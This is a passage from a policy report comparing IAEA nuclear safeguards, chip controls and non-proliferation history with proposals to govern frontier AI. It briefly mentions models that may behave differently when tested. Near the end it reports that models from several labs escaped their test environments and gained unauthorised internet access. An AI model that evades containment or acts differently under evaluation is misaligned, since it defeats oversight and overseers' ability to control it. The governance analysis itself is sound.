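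Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a guide, in an interview that AI Frontiers describes. But his detailed plan of July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, instead proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry regulates its own brokers under federal oversight. Companies whose models reached certain benchmark scores would share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but passing the body's assessment would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

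Hassabis hopes other countries will build on this American start to create shared standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* said it was unclear why Chinese rivals would listen to an American body, and noted that China had called for a global organisation open to every country. Hassabis's plan is still easier to act on than OpenAI's, largely because one government could carry it out.

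### How nuclear safeguards work

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons agrees to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. The state describes the design of each plant and divides its facilities into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure whatever enters or leaves. The operator records every receipt and shipment, and about once a year stops to count the material on hand. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the resulting list must give the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material.

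Inspectors compare the list with the plant's records, pick items at random, weigh them and measure their radiation. They then balance the books. If *B* is the amount at the beginning of the period, *R* the receipts, *S* the shipments and *E* the amount counted at the end, the "material unaccounted for" is

MUF = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*.

The agency judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The plutonium figure is not especially cautious, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg.

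Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium starts the year with 400 kg, receives 600 kg and ships 550 kg. It should have 450 kg left, but the operator counts only 444 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. Some plutonium may be stuck in pipes and filters, small weighing errors may have added up, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors can't tell which from the MUF alone, but they can calculate how often measurement error alone would produce a gap that large.

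If the measurement errors in the balance have a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the agency accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, it should investigate any gap above 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 kg. The missing 6 kg would trigger an investigation, and the agency would catch a state that removed 8 kg about 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 kg, the threshold rises to 8.2 kg. The missing 6 kg would then pass as ordinary error, and a state that removed 8 kg would escape notice slightly more than half the time.

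Errors also grow with the size of the plant. With an error of 1%, a plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting is therefore not enough, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. If an inspector measures a container and seals it, the next inspector can check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. A camera shows whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency also tries to detect a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon, so it checks separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month.

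These methods do not find material that a state never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which Chatham House treats as the exception in an otherwise extraordinarily successful record. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to sign. Those that sign must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of it.

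*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework on the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Balanced accounts help show that a declaration is correct, but checking that it is complete depends more on comparing different kinds of evidence. Krawec thinks the IAEA works because of this comparison. Its analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors measure and with information from other sources, and draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

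### Which tools transfer to AI

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. She considered each tool for model development and for computing hardware, and asked how technically difficult the equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether an IAEA for AI is a good idea, but she objects that critics tend to compare whole organisations and dismiss the analogy without looking at the tools.

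The agency's database of public information is the easiest of its tools to adapt for AI. Software searches for news reports, government documents, scientific articles and social media posts about the nuclear industry, and adds new material twice a day. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and analysts then confirm or discard the item. An AI version could collect model releases, research papers, patents and shipping data on chips. Independent researchers could build it without the consent of any company or state, and Krawec rates its feasibility as high.

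Voluntary reporting needs more adaptation, and Krawec rates it as medium. States can tell the IAEA about trade and research that they have no duty to declare, or report more often than their agreements require. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec would add incident reports, announcements of outside audits, and detailed results of attempts to make models misbehave. She suggests that the prospect of legislation might persuade companies to disclose more, because they would rather prove that they are checking their own systems than face new restrictions.

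The equivalent of the nuclear inventory would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low because it requires a central authority with the power to demand the list. Her rating is therefore little evidence of whether such an authority, once it existed, could use the tool. The more feasible tools work without an authority because they rely on what companies choose to reveal or fail to hide, so a company or state determined to cheat would run little risk of being caught by them.

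An inspector could apply the material balance to chips almost unchanged. If a data centre started with 100,000 chips, bought 20,000, retired 5,000 and now has 112,000, then 3,000 are missing, with no measurement error to allow for. The inspector would also need to know what the chips were doing, because a chip, unlike plutonium, is not dangerous in itself and may be training a dangerous model or processing insurance claims. The balance fails for model weights. If an employee copies them onto a portable drive, the company still has the original file, and the MUF is zero.

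AI also has no obvious counterpart to the tools nuclear inspectors use to measure the dangerous property itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of existing governance regimes, observes that inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material, but have no equivalent for an AI system's capabilities. It adds that inspectors of physical material need not be as capable as what they inspect, whereas anyone verifying an AI system's capabilities must be as capable as the system. This second claim may be too strong, because a tester can sometimes recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it. Still, a model, unlike a sample of plutonium, might behave differently because it is being tested, and Hassabis's plan includes tests for signs of deception.

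Some of the IAEA's other work may be easier to copy than safeguards. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points to its emergency centre, which shares information during a nuclear accident and lets countries ask for help. According to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October 2026 for an international body to keep a registry of serious security incidents involving AI and set standards for containing systems with advanced hacking abilities. Keeping a registry doesn't require measuring a physical material, as nuclear safeguards do, but enforcing the containment standards would require inspecting laboratories.

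The IAEA also helps states in good standing obtain nuclear technology, material and training, and Krawec suggests looking for an AI version of this bargain. Altman's July proposal to share technology with those who follow the rules is one candidate. It would attract countries that lack frontier models, but China, which has its own, would have less reason to join.

### Whether software defeats inspection

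In the Chatham House article, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argue that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI, because AI is essentially software and does not leave measurable traces as nuclear material does. They consider AI difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more developers publish their models.

This objection is convincing for a model that people have already downloaded, but weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which applies to the largest projects and would begin by tracking computing power and electricity. Inspectors can visit a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, even though its product is a file. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also concludes that workable ways to verify AI agreements exist, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. The objection becomes stronger again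 once training is over, because the weights can be moved out of the data centre.

Afina and Lewis prefer an approach like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they suggest a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The FDA approach resembles Hassabis's plan and has the same limitation. A review before release can stop a company from selling a dangerous model, but the company may already have been using it internally for months. If the fear is loss of control, that period matters as much as the release. The climate panel assesses evidence but doesn't carry out inspections, so a similar body could help governments agree on the risk but couldn't check whether a rival was complying with an agreement.

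### Whether inspection is the wrong aim

In their AI Frontiers article, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the purpose of the nuclear model as well as its methods. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel whose members supply material for power stations and withhold it from states that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can obtain, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling and expect Chinese firms to eventually catch up with today's suppliers. They also argue that AI's usefulness across the economy makes companies keen to spread it.

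Their description of a cartel fits the nuclear suppliers better than the inspectors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls belong to states and to arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, not to the IAEA. An inspectorate could check declared AI projects without controlling who bought chips. But without supply controls, it would have to rely more on searching for undeclared projects, which was the weakest part of nuclear safeguards before 1997.

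Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so whether a state has the bomb is close to a yes-or-no question. The strategic value of AI instead rises gradually with performance, as it does for engines or aircraft carriers. This makes it hard to find an equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg because the physics of plutonium does not change, but a compute threshold would go out of date. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> five years later, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Hassabis tries to solve this by using benchmark scores and updating the tests, perhaps every quarter, but someone would have to decide each time which scores count as dangerous.

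The two critics accept that superintelligence might have a yes-or-no effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. This matters because superintelligence is what OpenAI wanted to inspect. The critics have a good case against a nuclear-style regime for AI in general, but their case against an agency that left ordinary models alone depends much more on whether superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could recognise a project close to it.

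They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which help countries agree on standards for widely used technologies. That approach suits risks that every participant wants to avoid, since an airline gains nothing from a crash. It offers less protection against a company or government that expects to gain from breaking the rules first.

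### Who enforces the findings

Wasil examines what happened when inspectors or others found evidence of a breach. He uses one nuclear case, Iran, and two from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. The OPCW's formal powers are in some respects stronger than the IAEA's, since it can send a "challenge inspection" to a suspected member within 12 hours of notification.

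- **Iran.** After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, the IAEA investigated, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions led to negotiations and then to an agreement, in effect from 2016, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, which substantially weakened the deal.
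- **Syria.** In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons treaty. Russia, which can veto Security Council decisions, supported Syria, and stricter measures went no further.
- **Russia.** In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but there was no official OPCW investigation of the allegations.

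In the Iranian and Syrian cases, the inspectors established a breach, but what followed depended on the great powers. Enforcement would be even harder for an AI agency that reported to the Security Council, because the United States and China could each veto any punishment for running a forbidden project.

Wasil still thinks inspections are worthwhile. They give governments trusted information in a crisis, and the sanctions on Iran did produce a deal. He wants an AI agreement to give researchers time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Compliance would not have to be permanent, because a regime that weakened after a few decades could still achieve that. But if the research took longer than the agreement lasted, states would resume the race with whatever they had learned.

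### Iran in June 2025

Seven months after Wasil's article, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. During the bombing, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (Brundage, 2025). He says that an AI inspectorate would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. The IAEA arguably had similar access and a similar reputation in Iran, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but this did not prevent the war.

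Brundage nevertheless favours an IAEA for AI and thinks the comparison is better than many people believe. He argues that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones because only TSMC makes the most advanced chips and only ASML makes the machines TSMC depends on, whereas there are nine nuclear powers. This compares suppliers of equipment with owners of weapons. A better comparison would be with the firms and states that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. That group is also small, though larger than one, so computing supply chains may still be easier to monitor.

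Brundage is more cautious about what he calls the "last mile". Inspectors can detect large-scale uranium enrichment much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. He expects the same problem with AI. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but a hundred would be much harder and a thousand harder still. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

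An AI inspectorate might also have much less time to respond to cheating. The 2016 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that diplomats could respond if it began to cheat. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI might be hours, minutes or even seconds for some changes, though he says it could also be months. Monthly inspections, which are useful when cheating takes a year, would be nearly useless if it took hours, and an agency would need continuous monitoring inside the companies instead. Brundage suggests that AI auditors could do some of this monitoring, but nobody yet knows for which risks they would be reliable enough.

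The Iran crisis is weak evidence against inspection. Brundage thinks it might not have happened if the 2016 agreement had still been in force, and the inspectors did not cause the agreement's collapse. The crisis does count against treating an AI inspectorate as a substitute for agreement between governments. Brundage argues for the agency on the grounds that governments already agree on some things, such as not wanting AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build. Audits against a minimum standard could reassure each government that the others were at least taking basic precautions.

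### Which questions the proposal answers

| Question | IAEA safeguards | OpenAI, 2023 | Hassabis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Mainly NPT members without nuclear weapons | Superintelligence projects | Developers of frontier models |
| What must they do? | Declare nuclear material and admit inspectors | Accept inspections, audits and limits on deployment | Submit models for review before release |
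| At what threshold? | Defined types and amounts of nuclear material | Unspecified capability or compute | Benchmark scores, not yet set |
| How does anyone check? | Accounts, measurements, seals, cameras and samples | Inspections, with compute and energy tracking | Tests by the standards body and federal agencies |
| What follows a breach? | A report to the Security Council | No answer | Eventually, no deployment in the United States |
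| What if others refuse? | No power over states outside the treaty | No answer | The same test for foreign models in the US market |

OpenAI's text answers the first two questions and part of the fourth. It is underspecified by this report's standard, and in three years its endorsers have not added a threshold or a penalty. Even the companies' own plans for a frontier standards body, which Huxiu expects around the end of 2026, have run into a dispute over whether it should test models itself or leave that to third parties.

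The nuclear precedent is most useful for the fourth question, mainly for hardware. It provides a tested way to check an inventory, and the history of the Additional Protocol is a good reason to include undeclared sites from the start. It cannot provide the threshold, because no amount of compute corresponds to the plutonium needed for a bomb. Its way of handling breaches would also let the leading AI powers block their own punishment.

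A government could act now by taking the second of OpenAI's preliminary steps and imposing the regime at home, with its own compute threshold, inspectors and fines. That would fill in most of the table for domestic companies, but the regime would then resemble the IAEA less than a national nuclear regulator, which licenses power stations and can order an operator to shut down a reactor.

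## Controlling AI chips as fissile material is controlled

Most people who want to adapt nuclear controls to AI would have inspectors count chips. Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of a frontier model, because they are physical objects that can't be emailed across a border and very few firms can make the best ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) develops this argument and compares compute with uranium in an appendix. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes that paper's description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

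A large cluster of chips is detectable because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a manufacturer can refuse to sell them and a cloud company can close an account. They are quantifiable because anyone who knows how many chips a project has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most training compute the project could have used.

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling one is relatively simple (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Governments that control the material can therefore let some of the knowledge spread. If compute is the hardest thing to obtain for frontier AI, governments could likewise monitor the chips and leave most research alone.

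Kembery calls this approach "Big Compute". It suits regulators because few companies can afford the largest clusters, and because a model's abilities tend to rise with the compute used to train it. Officials can use the size of a planned training run to decide, before it starts, whether the model needs closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act includes a compute threshold for this purpose, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

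Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect. Newer chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a country that loses its supplier soon falls behind, whereas a stock of plutonium stays usable for decades.

### Access in return for rules

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan of 1953 offered countries nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. At least two proposals apply a similar bargain to AI. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together, mainly by controlling the supply of chips, to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments.

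Haydn Belfield, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has proposed a counterpart to the NPT. A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval published in Russian translation, describes it as allowing only states with adequate domestic regulation to have powerful chips. In Belfield's design, an international agency would certify each country's rules, and a country without a certificate could not import the chips.

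The open letters and OpenAI's plan for an inspectorate were weakest on what to do about states that refuse to take part. These schemes deny such states chips and can cut off the supply of a member that breaks the rules. This works only as long as outsiders cannot make enough chips themselves or smuggle them in. It is least effective against China, the country that matters most, because China already has a chip industry.

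Belfield's test of domestic regulation would also apply to the United States, the main supplier. The NPT let the United States keep its nuclear weapons, but on Kapoor and Narayanan's account it might fail this test. It would then have to pass new laws or claim an exemption, and an exemption would recreate the inequality for which non-nuclear states have long criticised the NPT.

According to Asterisk, civilian nuclear trade, especially under the Atoms for Peace programme, sped up the spread of the plants that can make bomb fuel. A government that wanted to share the benefits of AI without repeating this could offer access to models over the internet and keep the chips at home. It could later cut off that access, whereas it couldn't recall chips it had shipped. But the recipients would depend on the government's goodwill, and some would rather have the chips.

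### How inspectors could check what chips are doing

Counting chips does not show what they are computing, and companies will not let inspectors read their code. Baker looks for a way round this in mechanisms built into the chips. One rule he imagines would require a developer to stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set score. To check compliance he relies on a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, which works roughly as follows:

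1. From time to time, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a log of each large training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask which run each one came from.
4. They repeat a small part of that run to check that the log is genuine.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking only a sample of the chips. If a fraction *q* of the chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing a hidden run on 1,000 of them. In a data centre with a million chips, the chance of exposing a run of the same size would fall to about 26%. Large sites are therefore harder to inspect, as are large sites that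 handle plutonium. The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints, and it covers only the chips that inspectors know about.

Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that states have already managed in nuclear agreements. Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

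His evidence is encouraging but limited. He examined how non-proliferation treaties, US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans were verified, and found that the strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failures. But these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If a system has detected all three attempts to cheat, its detection rate could still be as low as 37%, because a system with that rate would detect all three about one time in twenty. Also, no one would know about a violation that inspectors missed.

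The conclusion also depends on unfinished engineering. Baker wanted methods that check a chip without exposing secrets or costing too much, and these were still being researched in 2023. His 2025 report with Kulp, Marks and other colleagues describes six largely independent approaches, which include security features inside the chips, separate devices that monitor them from outside, and ways of getting information from staff, such as whistleblower protection. The report concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

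States may not have to wait until they can verify everything before they reach an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could detect from a distance, and left underground tests alone. An AI agreement could similarly start with the largest data centres, although developers might move their activity to wherever the agreement did not apply, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

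Asterisk raises a more basic difficulty. There is broad agreement on which nuclear activities bring a state closer to a bomb, but many AI safety researchers worry just as much about losing control of a civilian system. In their view, the danger could remain even if every chip were accounted for, because the developer might have openly declared the dangerous run.

### A threshold that keeps moving

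Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. A chip emits nothing distinctive and fits in a suitcase. Engineers can partly make up for this by giving each chip a serial number and perhaps having it report its location. The number of chips needed for a given capability also keeps falling, and engineers can do less about that.

Physics fixes the critical mass of plutonium, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb designer can reduce it by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a reflector, but only so far. By contrast, if AI training becomes *f* times more efficient each year, a capability that takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today will take

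*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *f*<sup>*t*</sup>

after *t* years. A capability that costs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> after three years if efficiency tripled annually, and about 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> if it rose sixfold.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 13 months. An earlier study of image classifiers found that efficiency doubled more slowly, every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The table below shows how the range affects the search for a secret project. The figures are for a chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading 2023 chip, and a training run of 90 days.

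| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 |
| 1.9-fold (slow end of the interval) | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 470 |
| 2.7-fold (central estimate) | 5.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 160 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 120 |
| 4.8-fold (fast end of the interval) | 9.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 29 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 15 |

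A cluster of 3,200 chips needs several megawatts of power, while fifteen chips fit in two servers. Even at the slow end of the interval, the number of chips needed falls by 85% in three years, and newer chips would reduce it further.

Officials once had a similar worry about nuclear weapons. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that the cost of acquiring them might fall by a factor of two to five, which would let many more countries build them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by about that factor every year. Kembery also quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the total cost of training a model of a given ability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, he calculates, matching the best 2024 models in 2029 would cost about as much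 as a family car.

These projections could be wrong in either direction. Kembery points out that progress in shrinking models could level off. Some small models also depend on large ones for their ability. Microsoft, for example, trained its Phi series partly on text generated by GPT-3.5. A regime that halted frontier training would therefore remove one source of cheap imitations. But if frontier models start to automate AI research, efficiency could improve faster than any past estimate suggests.

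Chip controls are therefore best seen as a way to gain time. Suppose monitors could find any secret cluster of more than 1,000 chips but nothing smaller. A hidden cluster could achieve a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today after about five and a half years if efficiency grew at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, three years if it tripled annually, and two years if it rose sixfold annually. A government could lower its compute threshold as models became more efficient, but it would then have to license more and more ordinary users. Narayanan and Kapoor warned about this growing harshness.

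How much this matters depends on the danger. If a certain level of AI would let a small group make a biological weapon, the controls only delay the group's access to that AI, and governments would have to use the delay to prepare vaccines and other defences. If the danger comes from superintelligence, which may need far more compute than any existing model, monitoring the largest clusters could remain useful for longer. Companies with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they may stay ahead even as their old models become cheap to reproduce.

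### Copies that need few chips

Running a copy of a model takes much less hardware than training it. Training the model described earlier, with 500 billion adjustable numbers, would take about 19,000 of the chips assumed above for 90 days. If each number takes up one byte, the finished model fills 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight such chips. Chip controls that stopped a country or criminal group from training the model would do almost nothing to stop that country or group from running a copy.

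Someone can steal those weights, but often nobody has to, because the developer has published them. Kembery notes that giving away a model that cost enormous sums to train looks financially ruinous. Several companies have done so anyway, and Klyman and Piliero observe that little can then stop the model from spreading. The two experts in Foreign Affairs, quoted by Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, write that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release of a generally usable, improvable" capability.

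Chip controls therefore delay an outsider only until the same capability is available by the quickest other route. If an outsider would need four years to train a model but someone publishes an equally capable one after a year, the controls have provided a delay of one year. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones limits what chip controls can achieve alone, and a government that wanted a longer delay would also have to restrict publication and guard against theft. Kembery accordingly wants oversight of compute, better information security, and rules on who gets access to models. These additional measures are harder to enforce than a rule about chips, and restrictions on publication would also affect the many people who use open models for harmless purposes.

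Chips still matter after a model's weights have spread, because running many copies takes far more chips than running one. A government that wanted AI to do the work of a large research institute, or to attack thousands of computer networks at once, would need a great many chips for as long as the work lasted. Controlling chips is therefore more useful against dangers that depend on scale than against those for which one copy is enough.

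### Selling chips to China

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, he has also likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could be turned into weapons. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips in question, rejects such comparisons. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants customers in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

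Amodei's comparison is poor if taken literally, because a nuclear weapon has one use and most AI chips never do anything dangerous. Selling chips is closer to exporting reactors and fuel-making plants, which are used to produce electricity but also bring the buyer nearer to a bomb. This closer comparison still supports a serious objection to the sales, since civilian trade spread nuclear capability in the 1950s and 1960s.

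North Korea is also an odd comparison for China, which already has capable models and makes some chips of its own. Selling China more chips would let its developers train larger models sooner and run more copies of them. Someone who thinks a few months' lead will decide who builds superintelligence, or how carefully, could reasonably find even that alarming. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to bring gradual advantages, and anyone who shares that view would see a trade-off between revenue, influence and military risk.

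An important part of the dispute is how long China would take to replace the chips it could not buy. If its own manufacturers would soon fill the gap, a ban would mainly cost American companies sales and give Chinese firms a protected market. If they would need many years, the ban would preserve a real American lead. Nuclear history gives reason to distrust confident answers. A US intelligence report in 1949 put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at 1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came only months after the report.

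A ban on chip exports, whether or not it is wise, is one of the most actionable measures in the debate. It applies to identifiable companies and sets a threshold that engineers can measure, such as a chip's speed. Officials can check licences and shipments, prosecute smugglers, and press allied governments to adopt the same rules. The United States has had controls of this type since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people worried about advanced AI have nothing concrete to propose. But the US government adopted them to keep a military advantage over China, and a government with that goal may not want to slow its own companies.

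### How well non-proliferation worked

Anyone who wants to copy nuclear non-proliferation assumes that it worked, and it did when judged against early forecasts. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He relied on McNamara's study, which forecast eight new nuclear states within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only four of them built the bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

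However, forecasters can be wrong for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that the number of nuclear-armed states stayed low because most states weighed the advantages and drawbacks and chose not to build a bomb. He writes that the NPT was at first "more signal than barrier". States protected by an ally had less use for a bomb. After India's test in 1974, exporters tightened their rules, which made a bomb more expensive to acquire, and the threat of sanctions or attack added to the risk. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more.

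The Foreign Affairs essay gives the institutions less credit. It attributes much of the restraint to pressure from the superpowers and the expense of a weapons programme. It argues that the regime could do almost nothing to stop a state that was determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure. The table lists the essay's examples beside the nearest equivalent for AI.

| Why a state gave up or lost its programme | Examples | Nearest equivalent for AI |
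|---|---|---|
| An ally's pressure and protection | South Korea, Taiwan | The United States can press allies, but has no such hold over China |
| Cost | Sweden, Switzerland | A given capability gets cheaper every year |
| Domestic political change | Argentina, Brazil, South Africa | A government or electorate that turns against the technology |
| Sustained foreign pressure | Libya | Sanctions and refusal to sell chips |
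| Military attack | Iraq, Syria | Strikes on data centres |

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. South Korea chose to give up its programme, but under the threat of losing American military support, and Robichaud also counts pressure and protection among his causes. The accounts differ mainly over the norm. The evidence on that is hard to interpret, because a state that renounces the bomb under pressure has good reason to say it acted on principle. A better test is a state whose leaders had the means to build the bomb and no protector who forbade it. Sweden is such a case, and the Foreign Affairs article attributes its decision against the bomb to cost.

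For AI, the reasons states refrained from building nuclear weapons matter more than the number that built them. Sweden could do without nuclear weapons and remain rich and reasonably safe. A country that gave up frontier AI might forgo better medicine and faster economic growth, and no military alliance could make up for that. O'Keefe's promise to share the benefits is an attempt to compensate for this loss. Cost also restrains states less dependably when a capability gets cheaper every year. And most of the states that gave up nuclear weapons were weaker than those pressing them to do so, whereas an AI regime would have to restrain the strongest states.

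Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) is harsher, arguing that American power did far more than the NPT to prevent proliferation, and that an AI version of the treaty would fail because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the original was ratified. Both of the other accounts give the first claim some support. The count of four is wrong, since Israel built its bomb in 1967, before the treaty existed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so their weapons show that the treaty could not bind outsiders, but are little evidence of whether members keep their promises. North Korea did join, but left before testing a weapon. For AI, failing to bind outsiders would be a worse weakness than members breaking their promises if one outsider's mistake could endanger everyone.

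The Foreign Affairs article also stresses luck. It describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. These episodes undermine the belief that careful diplomacy explains 81 years without nuclear war. But they concern the use of nuclear weapons by states that already had them, while proposals to control chips draw on the limited spread of those weapons. If avoiding nuclear war took luck with only a few nuclear powers, limiting their number was all the more valuable.

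### Waiting for a shock

The Foreign Affairs article agrees with Chatham House that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. It acknowledges that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta recently escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised internet access, which alarmed officials in Washington. But it doubts that this will create lasting pressure for oversight, because the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

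However, Röhrlich points out that Hiroshima did not produce the non-proliferation regime by itself, and Baker dates serious negotiations to the years after the Cuban missile crisis, which killed very few people. India's 1974 test led suppliers to tighten their export rules, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to stronger inspections. In each case governments reacted to a warning before it was followed by a nuclear attack. But they already knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, while officials who read about an escaped AI model have no comparable event in mind.

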